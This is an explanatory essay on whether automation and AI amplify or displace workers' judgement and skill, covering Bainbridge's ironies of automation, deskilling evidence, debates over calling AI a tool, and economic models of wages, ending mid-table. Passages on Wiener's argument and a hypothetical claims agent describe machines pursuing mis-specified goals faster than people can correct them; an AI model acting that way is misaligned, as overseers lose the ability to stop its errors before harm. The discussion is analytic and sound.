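# Whether automation amplifies or displaces human judgement and skill at work

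## What it means for automation to amplify or displace judgement

Automation is the use of machines to do work, including mental work, that people did before. Autopilots, chemical-plant controllers and AI systems that write, diagnose and program all take over part of a job and leave the rest to a person. The machine may extend what that person can do and decide, or it may take away the decisions and the practice that made them competent. Engineers, sociologists and psychologists have argued about this since at least the 1960s, partly because they measure different things.

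Suppose a claims assessor at an insurance company reads each file, decides whether the policy covers the damage and writes to the customer. A claim takes her 60 minutes, and her letters average 70 points out of 100 in her supervisor's spot checks. The company then gives her an AI assistant that reads the file, proposes a decision and drafts the letter. Six months later, a claim takes 40 minutes and the letters score 80. One morning the assistant stops working, and the letters she writes that day, on ordinary claims, score 60. The supervisor also picks ten of her recent decisions and asks her to explain them. She can explain four, down from nine out of ten before she had the assistant.

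The worker now works faster and better with the assistant, but her skill without it has fallen. So has her control, meaning the degree to which her own intentions and reasons determine what happens. A manager who tracks only output would expand use of the assistant, while a colleague in charge of training might want to stop it, even though both had read the figures correctly.

### The basic terms

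Amplification means that automation raises what a person can achieve while their judgement still shapes the result. Economists often call this augmentation. Displacement means that automation takes over a judgement or skill, so the person's own no longer affects the result. The test is whether the result would have changed if the person had judged differently. If an insurance assessor signs every letter that software drafts, the customer would have received the same letter whatever she thought of the claim. Amplification and displacement can both happen in one job. The assessor may no longer judge whether a policy covers storm damage, but still decide which claims look fraudulent and have more time to do so.

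Displacement often begins with cognitive offloading, which is handing a mental task to a tool such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI system. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, point out that people have long done this to save effort and avoid mistakes, and typically welcome the result. The danger grows when people offload the checking as well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes two forms of it in medicine. A doctor may miss a problem because no alert appeared, or drop a correct judgement because the system advised otherwise.

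Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had, through lack of practice. Each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) observes of medical training, but the skill still declines as these acts accumulate. Never-skilling is a beginner's failure to acquire a skill because the tool did the practice work. It is harder to detect because a recruit who has used the assistant since her first day has no earlier score to compare with her present one, as an experienced assessor does. She can only be compared with recruits who trained without it. A beginner may also learn faulty reasoning by accepting wrong output uncritically, which *AI In Dental Education*, following a Perspective article in *Nature Medicine*, calls mis-skilling.

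How far could such losses spread? Cash and colleagues separate learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying, from basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Training programmes have generally failed to produce broad improvements in the basic abilities, so the same abilities may also resist erosion, and the cost of offloading may stay with the particular skill that a person hands over. Cash and colleagues leave open what decades of use, or use in early childhood, would do. (Economists divide skill differently, into carrying out a step, noticing what is worth doing and choosing the right action.)

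The assessor's assistant proposes a decision and waits for her response. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps, using software tools, with little human input between them. An agent that read the file, decided the claim and paid it could do something the assessor never intended before she could stop or correct it. This loss of control can happen even to a person whose skills are intact.

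### Engelbart and Braverman

The founding text of the hopeful view, that automation amplifies judgement, is *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office. Engelbart wanted to increase people's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His example is an architect working at a three-foot screen with a computer as "clerk". The architect places a building on a steep hillside, tries out walls and moves the structure about, while the clerk draws whatever view he asks for. The clerk also works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but the architect decides what to do about it.

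Engelbart counted four means of augmentation: physical artifacts, language, methods of working, and the training that makes a person able to use the other three. In his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to the trained person and these means together, and he said he was not trying to raise native intelligence. (*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the habit of calling AI a tool back to Engelbart, but that habit is disputed.) Engelbart's framework therefore gives a reason to expect better assisted performance (the speed or quality of work while the tool is available), but not better unaided performance (the same person's speed or quality when the tool is absent).

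In one of his demonstrations, Engelbart fastened a pencil to a brick and wrote more slowly and less precisely with it, but he had not forgotten how to write. Likewise, a person who does worse without a tool than with it has not necessarily lost skill, so evidence of deskilling has to compare unaided work now with unaided work before.

Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), looked at machinery on the shop floor, where the employer buys the machine and decides who does what with it. He started with Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". From 1880, Taylor experimented on metal cutting for twenty-six years and reduced it to twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. He put the results into a special slide rule, and machinists then had to follow instructions derived from it instead of using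 their own experience. Taylor wanted to move all possible "brain work" from the shop to a planning department, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution.

Braverman's best example is numerical control, in which a coded tape guides a machine tool. A skilled machinist already knew most of what the programming required, and Braverman saw no practical reason he couldn't do the whole job. Employers almost always split it among a programmer who planned the cuts, a typist who punched the tape and an operator who tended the machine, because each cost less than a machinist and management kept control of the planning. One respondent to a University of Michigan survey said that training an operator by conventional methods cost about twelve times as much as under numerical control.

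Taylor answered such criticism by saying that labourers would move up to machinists' work and machinists would become foremen. Braverman granted that growing industries did open such places, but held that they masked a long decline in the skill of the working class as a whole. Later readers reduced his book to the claim that capitalism makes work steadily simpler, though Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that he had himself called that claim too simple. Whoever is right about the long decline, the numerical-control machine was compatible with either arrangement, so a study of what a technology does to workers is always partly a study of how somebody chose to organise the work. The case also shows that skill can be displaced without being lost, since the machinist knew as much as before when the tape arrived but his job no longer required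 that knowledge.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engelbart described an architect who is busy all day, and Braverman described an operator whose job has had the thinking taken out of it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a third worker, an operator who has little to do until something goes wrong and then has to take over. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

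The argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them. The two main tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can hide a fault, because it compensates for a drift until the drift is too large to correct. There is also a logical problem with asking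 a person to check the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". The company installed the computer because it can decide faster than a person and use more information, so a person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what basis a person should approve the computer's.

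Manual skill fades without use, beginning with fine timing, so a formerly expert operator who takes over after months of watching may push the process into oscillation and be unable to tell whether the plant or his own clumsiness is at fault. He is also slow to recall knowledge he seldom uses, and he lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who controlled by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but in an emergency there is no time for this. Since a takeover usually means that something unusual has happened, he needs more skill than average despite his lack of recent practice.

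Bainbridge also anticipated never-skilling. The automated plants of 1983 relied on monitors who had once been manual operators, and the next generation could not be expected to have the same skills. Short periods of hands-on control in every shift would help, as would simulators, although simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience on the job.

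If the claims assessor's assistant fails on one day in twenty, her average quality is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 79, far above the 70 she managed alone. The average would stay above 70 until the assistant failed half the time, so her lost skill would hardly matter if failures came on random days. Bainbridge would reply that they don't, because automation tends to fail on unusual cases, where an unpractised person does worst and a mistake may do the most harm.

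*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's experiments, and the evidence has always been mixed. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Later aviation research, reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), found that pilots' manual flying skills were largely intact, but that they had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Bainbridge's argument also depends on time pressure. An assessor who can put a doubtful letter aside until the afternoon is better placed than an operator with seconds to act, though she still has to notice that the letter is doubtful.

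### What each kind of study can establish

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to work with or without the automation. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference larger than luck would produce comes from the automation. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. This is good evidence that the assistant reduced what people learned from that task. The trial cannot show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have, because that would take months of use and a test of those skills.

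An observational before-and-after study follows real workers through a change that nobody randomized. It can cover long periods and experienced staff, but whatever else changed at the same time may explain the result. Experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it afterwards. The cause of this drop remains open. It looks like deskilling, but Margondai and colleagues object that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only nineteen doctors, and that other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

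Self-reports, from surveys and interviews, show what people believe, how they use a system and why. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters described learning about unfamiliar jobs with AI's help, and some junior staff feared that they could no longer do parts of their work without it. Test scores would not have revealed this. Self-reports are much weaker evidence of skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) infers skill erosion partly from participants' stated confidence, which may not match their competence. In an experiment described in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and found the work easier with it, even in cases where a right answer turned into a wrong one.

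An incident report describes one failure, sometimes step by step, which shows that such a failure can happen but gives little indication of how often. Three reports of an agent paying a fraudulent claim would suggest a much higher failure rate if agents had handled three hundred claims than if they had handled three million, and reports seldom include that total. Bainbridge noted a further difficulty with data on designers' errors: people report some kinds of error more readily than others, and may disagree about where an error came from.

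### Evidence for each answer

Rising output is weak evidence for either amplification or displacement, since both predict it. A better test would be to insert wrong proposals among the assistant's drafts. If the assessor overturns most of the wrong ones and keeps the sound ones, her judgement still shapes the result. If she accepts both at the same rate, the assistant has displaced her judgement, even if the letters score well. It also helps to know how the assistant would score alone. If the letters score 80, they are a joint achievement if the assistant would score 72 alone, but the assessor has added nothing to the score if it would reach 80 without her.

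To measure changes in skill, researchers would have to test assessors without the assistant on comparable claims, before adoption and at intervals after it, and also test a similar group who never received the assistant. Deskilling would appear as a fall in an assessor's score relative to both her earlier score and the other group's. Recruits have no pre-adoption score, so they can only be compared with the other group. Control would have to be measured separately, for instance by checking whether an assessor can give reasons for a decision and whether she can halt or reverse one in time.

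Even a clear loss of unaided skill would not always count against the automation. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills, despite fears that arithmetic would decline. Losing a skill matters when someone will need it because the machine is unavailable or wrong, or needs it to learn something else. For example, an insurance assessor probably needs to know why a policy excludes flood damage, but probably doesn't need to remember the layout of the standard letter.

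## Whether AI is properly called a tool

People who call an AI system a tool usually mean that it has no aims of its own, that the user directs it, that it extends something the user can do, and that the user answers for the result. If all four were true of the claims assessor's AI assistant, it would amplify her judgement almost by definition. But even if the assistant has no aims of its own, it may draft a letter whose reasoning she never directed, and she may still have to answer for that letter.

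### A test for tools

In *Just a metatool?*, Dron, a professor at Athabasca University in Canada, defines a tool by five attributes. It is an object, which may be digital or even a procedure; it has a purpose; it can extend an actor's capabilities; the actor performs some organised action with it; and that action changes something other than the tool. Whether something is a tool therefore depends as much on how it is used as on what it is. A pebble is a tool when someone sharpens a knife with it, but not when it sits inside concrete.

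With machines, the hard part is deciding whether the actor performs the organised action. A dish sponge meets this condition because the person does the washing. A dishwasher does not, because the machine does the washing, even though a person needs some skill to load it. Dron calls it an appliance. A vacuum cleaner falls in between, since the motor sucks up the dirt while a person steers the nozzle. The same test sorts five other things as follows.

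| Object | What the person does | What the machine does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Aims and times every blow | Delivers the force | Tool |
| Spreadsheet | Chooses the figures and writes the formulas | Calculates | Tool |
| Autopilot | Sets height and heading | Flies the aircraft | Appliance |
| Chatbot | Writes a request and reads the answer | Composes the answer | Metatool |
| Coding agent | States a goal and reviews the program | Plans the steps, edits files, runs tests | Metatool |

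A spreadsheet may recalculate a thousand cells by itself, but every result follows from formulas the user wrote. With a chatbot, the user's tool is the prompt, while the chatbot organises the work and may use other tools, such as web crawlers and programming languages. Dron calls such a system a "metatool". The nearest comparison is a sheepdog, which takes commands and does the herding. But a dog has wants of its own, whereas Dron thinks generative AI acts on its user's intentions.

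Dron worries that the word "tool" leads people to think they are using their own abilities when they are using the machine's. For example, an assessor who thinks of her AI assistant as a better pen may mistake its reasoning for her own.

However, the test gives no single answer for a chatbot. A novelist who asks for synonyms for one word is still doing the writing, but a student who asks for a whole essay is not. The test also puts the chatbot and the coding agent in the same category, although the agent may take hundreds of steps between instructions. That difference probably matters more to the user's control than the category does.

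### Agents and workers

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent and "not just another tool". He said that a knife's owner decides whether to cut salad or kill someone with it, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". He also said that AI can learn and change by itself. That is doubtful for most systems in use, since Margondai and colleagues note that deployed models lack human-like continual learning and tend to lose old abilities when developers train them on new material. His claim that AI can make decisions is sounder, since a coding agent can choose which file to change when its user hasn't specified one.

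Harari had made much the same remark on *The Daily Show*, and Margaryan (2025) replied to it in *AI is not an agent*, written for the Oxford Internet Institute. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. Calling AI a competitor or a collaborator therefore, in Margaryan's view, gives it a status it lacks and draws attention away from the people who design and control it. Margaryan wants AI to be an advanced tool that stays firmly under human control.

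Harari and Margaryan mostly use "agent" to mean different things. For Harari, it is enough that a system can make choices its user did not make, while Margaryan requires it to reflect on its conduct. A coding agent can meet Harari's standard without meeting Margaryan's. The demand that AI should stay under human control is a recommendation, which nobody would need to make if being a tool guaranteed control.

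Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, argues against calling AI a tool. Excel is a tool because people use it, Huang said, but AI does work and uses tools itself, as the coding agent Cursor uses a code editor. O'Reilly (2025), in *Jet Planes for the Mind*, answers that Amazon's website has used tools for years, so by Huang's reasoning it would be a worker too. The website searches a catalogue, calls one program to work out the tax and another to take payment, and sends instructions to warehouse robots and drivers. O'Reilly stresses instead that a person starts the AI's work, wants the problem solved and judges whether the result is good.

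But starting a job is a small part of steering it. Someone asked O'Reilly whether an agent was really like other software if a person could give it 250 words of instructions and have it go through a room of documents and underwrite a loan. O'Reilly replied that anyone who trusted AI to do this would be taking a very big risk. That reply concerns reliability, but making the agent more reliable would not give the person any more say over the loan.

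O'Reilly also argues that the choice of word matters because executives who think of AI as a worker are likely to automate what their company already does, while those who think of it as a tool will push staff towards harder problems. This argument extends Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a "bicycle for the mind", which economists have since turned into a formal model. O'Reilly's guess about executives is plausible, but it isn't supported by data on how they behave.

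Asking the systems does not help much, because developers' training influences how a model describes itself. ChatGPT's answer to Dron was that it is a tool, and Claude's to O'Reilly was that it never initiates anything.

### Partners and supertools

The idea of the computer as a partner is older than any of these systems. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) describes tracking his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, then saw the answer in seconds. He was embarrassed by how much his choice of what to attempt depended on whether the clerical work was feasible. He wanted a computer that would take over this work and also help to formulate problems, so that a person could think with it as with "a colleague whose competence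 supplements your own".

Tong reads Licklider's partnership between people and computers as co-equal, and as the origin of the teammate description. Licklider's own account is less equal. People set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle very unlikely situations. The computer has a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant. Licklider also thought the arrangement would be temporary, because machines might eventually outdo the brain in most kinds of thinking. He suggested that the partnership might be used for about 15 years, but added that it could be 10 or 500.

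Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wants designers to stop describing AI as a teammate and to build "supertools". He treats automation and human control as separate scales and argues that a system can be high on both, although designers have often assumed that more automation must mean less control. A digital camera automates a lot, including light sensing and image stabilisation, but the photographer decides what the picture looks like. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists information-rich displays, direct manipulation and reversible actions as the features of a supertool. The Next Web (2022) gives the example of sliders that let a listener steer a music recommender. Supertools are meant to keep responsibility clear because, as Shneiderman's lecture slides put it, "only humans are liable, legally and morally".

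The camera is a favourable case because the photographer sees the picture at once and can take another. A claims assistant could come close to this by marking the policy clauses behind each proposed decision and letting the assessor change its interpretation of a clause to see whether the decision changes. An equivalent is harder to imagine for an agent that takes several hundred steps before anyone checks them.

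Defenders of the word "teammate" have two replies. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) reports that critics of Shneiderman's view say it confuses a teammate of humans with a human teammate. A machine can work with people on interdependent parts of a problem without being like a person. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025) argues that designers get deeper criticism by treating AI components as distinct personas, such as a hostile critic, than by thinking of them as tools. This claim is about usefulness, so it could be true even if the personas are a fiction.

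Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects to describing AI as a partner because this leaves out some of the people involved. The programmers who make ordinary software such as Photoshop and the designers who use it both get pay and credit for their work. AI also relies on people who label its training examples. Some of them, in Kenya, earned less than two dollars an hour for work on ChatGPT's toxicity filters. Sarkar argues that calling the system a collaborator gives their credit to a machine, and points out that nobody speaks of carpenter-hammer collaboration. Sarkar grants, however, that people adopted the phrase "human-AI collaboration" with good intentions, to answer the fear that machines would replace workers.

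This is a better argument against "collaborator" than for "tool", because a user who thinks of a chatbot as a hammer is no more likely to think of the labellers. Sarkar's later *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) moves somewhat away from the comparison with a hammer. It proposes that AI act as a "provocateur" that raises fallible objections to the user's thinking, and accepts that a good collaborator does this too.

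In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), Autor, an economist at MIT, and Manyika, of Google, keep the word "tool" and divide tools into two kinds. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, work without oversight and replace the user's expertise. Collaboration tools, such as chainsaws and stethoscopes, are useful only if the user supplies the expertise. An AI system can be either, but not both at once in the same task. An automation tool has to be nearly flawless, while a stethoscope only has to leave the doctor better informed. Autor and Manyika add that a machine built to automate a task makes a poor collaborator if it falls short, and they cite an experiment in which an AI's predictions did not, on average, help radiologists.

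Their main example comes from the cockpit. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged, as its designers intended. The crew were startled, had little recent practice in flying by hand, and faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages. They put a sound aircraft into a fatal stall. A head-up display projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight but leaves the flying to the pilot. If it fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. Airlines have found that their planes have fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with these displays than with automatic landing systems. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because pilots may use the two in different conditions.

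Autor and Manyika also observe that experts tend to try out ideas on a chatbot, while novices often treat the same chatbot as an oracle. So a system's design alone does not determine which kind of tool it will be.

### Wiener's argument from speed

The crew of Flight 447 had a few minutes to understand what was happening. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had considered what happens when people have too little time. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts by rejecting the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. An IBM checkers program went over the record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as mobility and the value of pieces lost.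 After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who wrote it. A machine can therefore adopt a strategy that its maker did not foresee.

A machine works faster than people do, so even if they can eventually understand its behaviour, they may do so only long after it has finished, when criticism can no longer prevent the damage. An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compares the supervisor to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he does not feel his body's position. If people cannot correct the machine while it runs, they must be sure before it starts that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

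One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but leave the country destroyed.

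A person can correct a mistake only if the time they need to notice, understand and stop it (*D*) is shorter than the time before it does irreversible harm (*H*). Suppose an agent settles 30 insurance claims an hour and a supervisor reviews its work every eight hours. If the agent misreads a clause, it can get 240 claims wrong before she looks. That may not matter much if the company can reclaim the money, because *H* is then long. Otherwise, the company needed to give the agent correct instructions at the start or delay the payments. Wiener's conclusion holds for action that is both fast and irrevocable, and much office work is neither. The reversible actions Shneiderman insists on lengthen *H*.

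Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes him as writing that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are those of the programmer, "as specified in advance", or follow from them by rules. But the bottle factory also has no will, and it ruins its owner by carrying out an intention that he specified badly in advance.

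Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting a machine to be both intelligent and obedient. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. As an AI system's judgement improves, its user has more to gain by leaving decisions to it, and a user who does so directs less of the work.

### AI as part of the mind

A different objection to "tool" is that it puts too much distance between the person and the machine. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that an object outside the head can be part of a person's mind. In their thought experiment, a man called Otto has a failing memory and uses a notebook to look up what other people would remember. According to the summary by Margondai and colleagues, the notebook counts as part of his mind because it is reliably available and easy to consult, and because Otto automatically endorses what he reads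 there. If a chatbot also counted, it would be hard to say that it had displaced the user's judgement, since its judgement would be part of the user's own.

Margondai and colleagues object that nobody should endorse a chatbot's output automatically. Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but language models tend to express 80 to 100% confidence whether or not they are right, so a careful user consults the model as one might consult an adviser. A user who endorses everything shows automation bias. Otto also wrote his notebook's entries himself, whereas a chatbot's answer may rest on reasons its user has never considered.

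The objection depends on how reliable the system is. Few people check a calculator's long division, and an AI system equally dependable on one narrow kind of question might deserve the same trust. For present systems, Margondai and colleagues prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders", which does not require users to endorse the system's output automatically. Unlike a notebook, an extender is adaptive and capable, so its user risks losing the ability it extends, becoming dependent on it and being open to manipulation through it.

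### When the AI calls on the person

Licklider distinguished the partnership he proposed from systems in which people remain only to do what engineers found infeasible to automate. Such people, he wrote, are there "more to help than to be helped". In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the AI leads and calls on the person much as it would call on a piece of software. Each participant first filled in a questionnaire about their abilities, the information they held and the decisions they wanted to make themselves. The AI then divided up the task and asked for the participant's input on steps that needed one of these. In the comparison version, the person led and called on the AI. Both versions ran on GPT-4o with the same time limits.

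The experiment had 32 participants, aged 21 to 35. Half planned trips within a budget and a set of booking rules, and half outlined stories. Each participant did one 15-minute task with the AI leading and one with the person leading, in balanced order. The travel plans averaged 86.7% for accuracy when the AI led and 72.7% when the person led. An automated grader gave the AI-led stories an average score of 68.4 and the person-led stories 58.6. Twenty independent raters also favoured the AI-led stories, with an average win rate of 0.61 against 0.37. Participants reported less mental effort when the AI led on both tasks, but the difference for travel planning could have been due to chance.

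These are sizeable gains in assisted performance, but their cause is unclear. The AI-led version also guided people step by step, drew out their preferences and encouraged them, so the gains may have come from better questions, regardless of who led. Tang and colleagues say they report only significant results, so it is hard to tell how many other measures showed no difference. They did not test anyone without the AI, and fifteen minutes would be too short to change a skill.

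Tang and colleagues insist that "tool" describes only how the system coordinates the work, and does not reduce the person's authority. Participants made real choices, for example between cost and comfort, and these shaped the plan. But the AI took over deciding when there was a choice to make, and some participants said they felt "carried along". A traveller who hates early flights keeps her authority if the system asks about departure times, but if it never asks, she has to spot the problem in the finished itinerary.

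### Steering the work and answering for it

Much of the dispute over whether AI is a tool confuses how much the user controls an AI system with who should be responsible for what it does. Researchers can study control case by case, by finding out who chose the goal, who chose the steps, and whether the user could see what was happening in time to stop it. These findings do not directly settle who should be responsible, which is a moral and legal question.

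A shepherd does not organise the dog's movements, but may still have to answer for the harm if the dog kills a neighbour's lamb. Employers often answer for mistakes by employees, whom nobody would call tools. So Harari could be right that AI is an agent and Shneiderman right that only humans are liable. Calling something a tool also does not show that its user is to blame. A carpenter has full control of a hammer, but the manufacturer should answer for the harm if a defect sends the head flying.

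This matters most to people in the supervisor's position. If the agent gets 240 claims wrong before her evening review, the company might argue that she is responsible because the agent was a tool she was using. But if she did not write its instructions, set its speed or decide how often its work was reviewed, then by Wiener's reasoning she could not have prevented the errors. It would be fairer to hold the people who made those choices responsible.

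An AI system may not be the tool of the person using it. Dron observes that Amazon's search pushes products Amazon would like to sell, so if it is anyone's tool, it is Amazon's rather than the shopper's. Similarly, if an insurer set its claims assistant to favour low payouts, the assistant would be the insurer's tool, even though the assessor types into it.

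## Economic models of which skills gain value, and the wage and hiring data

An AI assistant that drafts good letters makes the ability to draft letters less scarce. Whether the person using it then earns more or less depends on what else her job requires and how many other people could do that job. Economists have several models of this effect, all concerned with the market value of a skill, which can fall while workers remain as skilled as before, as it did for the machinists Braverman described.

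### The bicycle model

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide a worker's ability into three parts. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out a step of work once the worker knows what to do. For a claims assessor, this includes reading the file and drafting the letter. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice something worth starting or improving. The assessor might use it to spot that two unrelated claims give the same phone number. Payoff judgement is the ability to choose the right action once the situation is known, for example whether to pay, refuse or send a surveyor.

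In this model, a tool makes a given effort more likely to succeed or less costly, and makes extra effort less worthwhile, so it replaces implementation skill. To see its effect on opportunity judgement, suppose a designer is improving a product. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability *g*, which measures her opportunity judgement. Carrying it out brings a net gain *M*, the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort, and she then looks for another. The work ends the first time she finds nothing.

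Let *V* be the total she can expect when she starts looking. With probability *g* she gains *M* and is back where she started, with *V* still ahead of her. Otherwise she gets nothing more. So

*V* = *g*(*M* + *V*), and therefore *V* = *gM* / (1 − *g*).

A designer with *g* = 0.5 can expect one improvement before she runs out of ideas, while a designer with *g* = 0.9 can expect nine. If *M* is 1, their totals are 1 and 9. If design software raises *M* to 1.5 for both, the first designer's total rises by 0.5 and the second's by 4.5. Each gains 50%, so the ratio between them stays the same, but the gap grows from 8 to 12. A tool always complements opportunity judgement in this absolute sense.

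The result holds only if the tool does not change *g*. That assumption is reasonable for design software, but an AI system can also propose improvements. If it raised the weaker designer's *g* from 0.5 to 0.9, she would gain far more from it than her colleague, and her own ability to spot improvements would matter less.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate payoff judgement with a doctor whose AI system helps with diagnosis. A correct diagnosis is worth little unless the doctor knows how to treat the condition, so the system should be worth most to doctors who know their treatments. But it also gives them a reason to put less effort into diagnosis. Suppose one doctor knows the right treatment for 90% of conditions and another for 50%, and each diagnoses 70% of patients correctly alone. They then treat 63% and 35% of patients correctly, a gap of 28 points. If the system raises correct diagnoses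 to 80% even after both doctors put in less effort, the gap grows to 32 points and payoff judgement becomes more valuable. If their effort falls so much that only 60% of diagnoses are correct, the gap shrinks to 24 points.

A rise in *V* does not always mean that the assisted work is better, because *V* also counts the effort the worker saves. In the simplest version of the diagnosis model, accuracy always rises, but Agrawal and colleagues show that this is not true in general. A doctor might choose a tool that makes her diagnoses slightly worse if it saves her enough effort. In the formula they use to study inequality, improving the tool saves effort but leaves the success rate unchanged, so the worker is better off but a patient or customer would notice no difference.

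### Why inequality may fall and then rise

Agrawal and colleagues assume that pay reflects *V*. A tool then narrows pay gaps by saving more effort for people with little implementation skill, who would have had to work harder to do what it does. But it also widens them, because people with good opportunity judgement use it more often.

For example, a designer who spots improvements half the time and gains 100 from each has a *V* of 100. A colleague with half her implementation skill gains only 50 from each improvement but spots them 60% of the time, so his *V* is 0.6 × 50 / 0.4 = 75. A modest tool that adds 12.5 to her gain from each improvement and 25 to his closes the gap, raising *V* to 112.5 for both. A tool twice as good adds 25 and 50, which puts him ahead, with a *V* of 150 to her 125.

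Agrawal and colleagues also derive that inequality eventually rises among workers who differ only in implementation skill. That result holds only if the formula allows negative effort. With the same tool and equal judgement, a more skilled worker can always do at least as well as a less skilled one, so the rise has to come from differences in judgement.

They suggest that computers have already reached the stage of rising inequality, while AI is still at the earlier one, because the weakest workers gained most from AI in most workplace studies, including a well-known one in a call centre. This is more an interpretation than a test, since few studies measure the kinds of skill separately. The closest they found to one that does is an experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger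 ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. If clarity is mainly implementation and refutation mainly judgement, the tool replaced implementation and complemented judgement, but this conclusion depends heavily on classifying the skills that way.

The model also compares a person using a tool with a machine working alone. Somebody has to specify the machine's judgement in advance, so Agrawal and colleagues assume that the machine will miss some opportunities that a person would spot. The effect compounds. If *g* is 0.9 for the person and 0.81 for the machine, the person can expect nine improvements and the machine about 4.3, so the machine must gain about twice as much from each to be worth using. They conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because they increase the value of the person's judgement. However, this assumes that the machine's judgement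 stays fixed while the tools improve, which is a strong assumption for AI because the same model can serve as an assistant or run as an agent.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Pay also depends on how many other people could do the job. In the model in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), a job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over. Experts can do everything that less expert workers can do, but not the reverse. If software takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones, produce more and remain scarce, so their wages rise. If it takes over the hard tasks, people who could not do those tasks can enter the job, which holds wages down.

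Their two main examples are accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing of goods, which had taken some training, and kept the counting and shelf-stocking.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
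| Tasks computers took over | Mostly inexpert | Mostly expert |
| Employment, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Hourly wage after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

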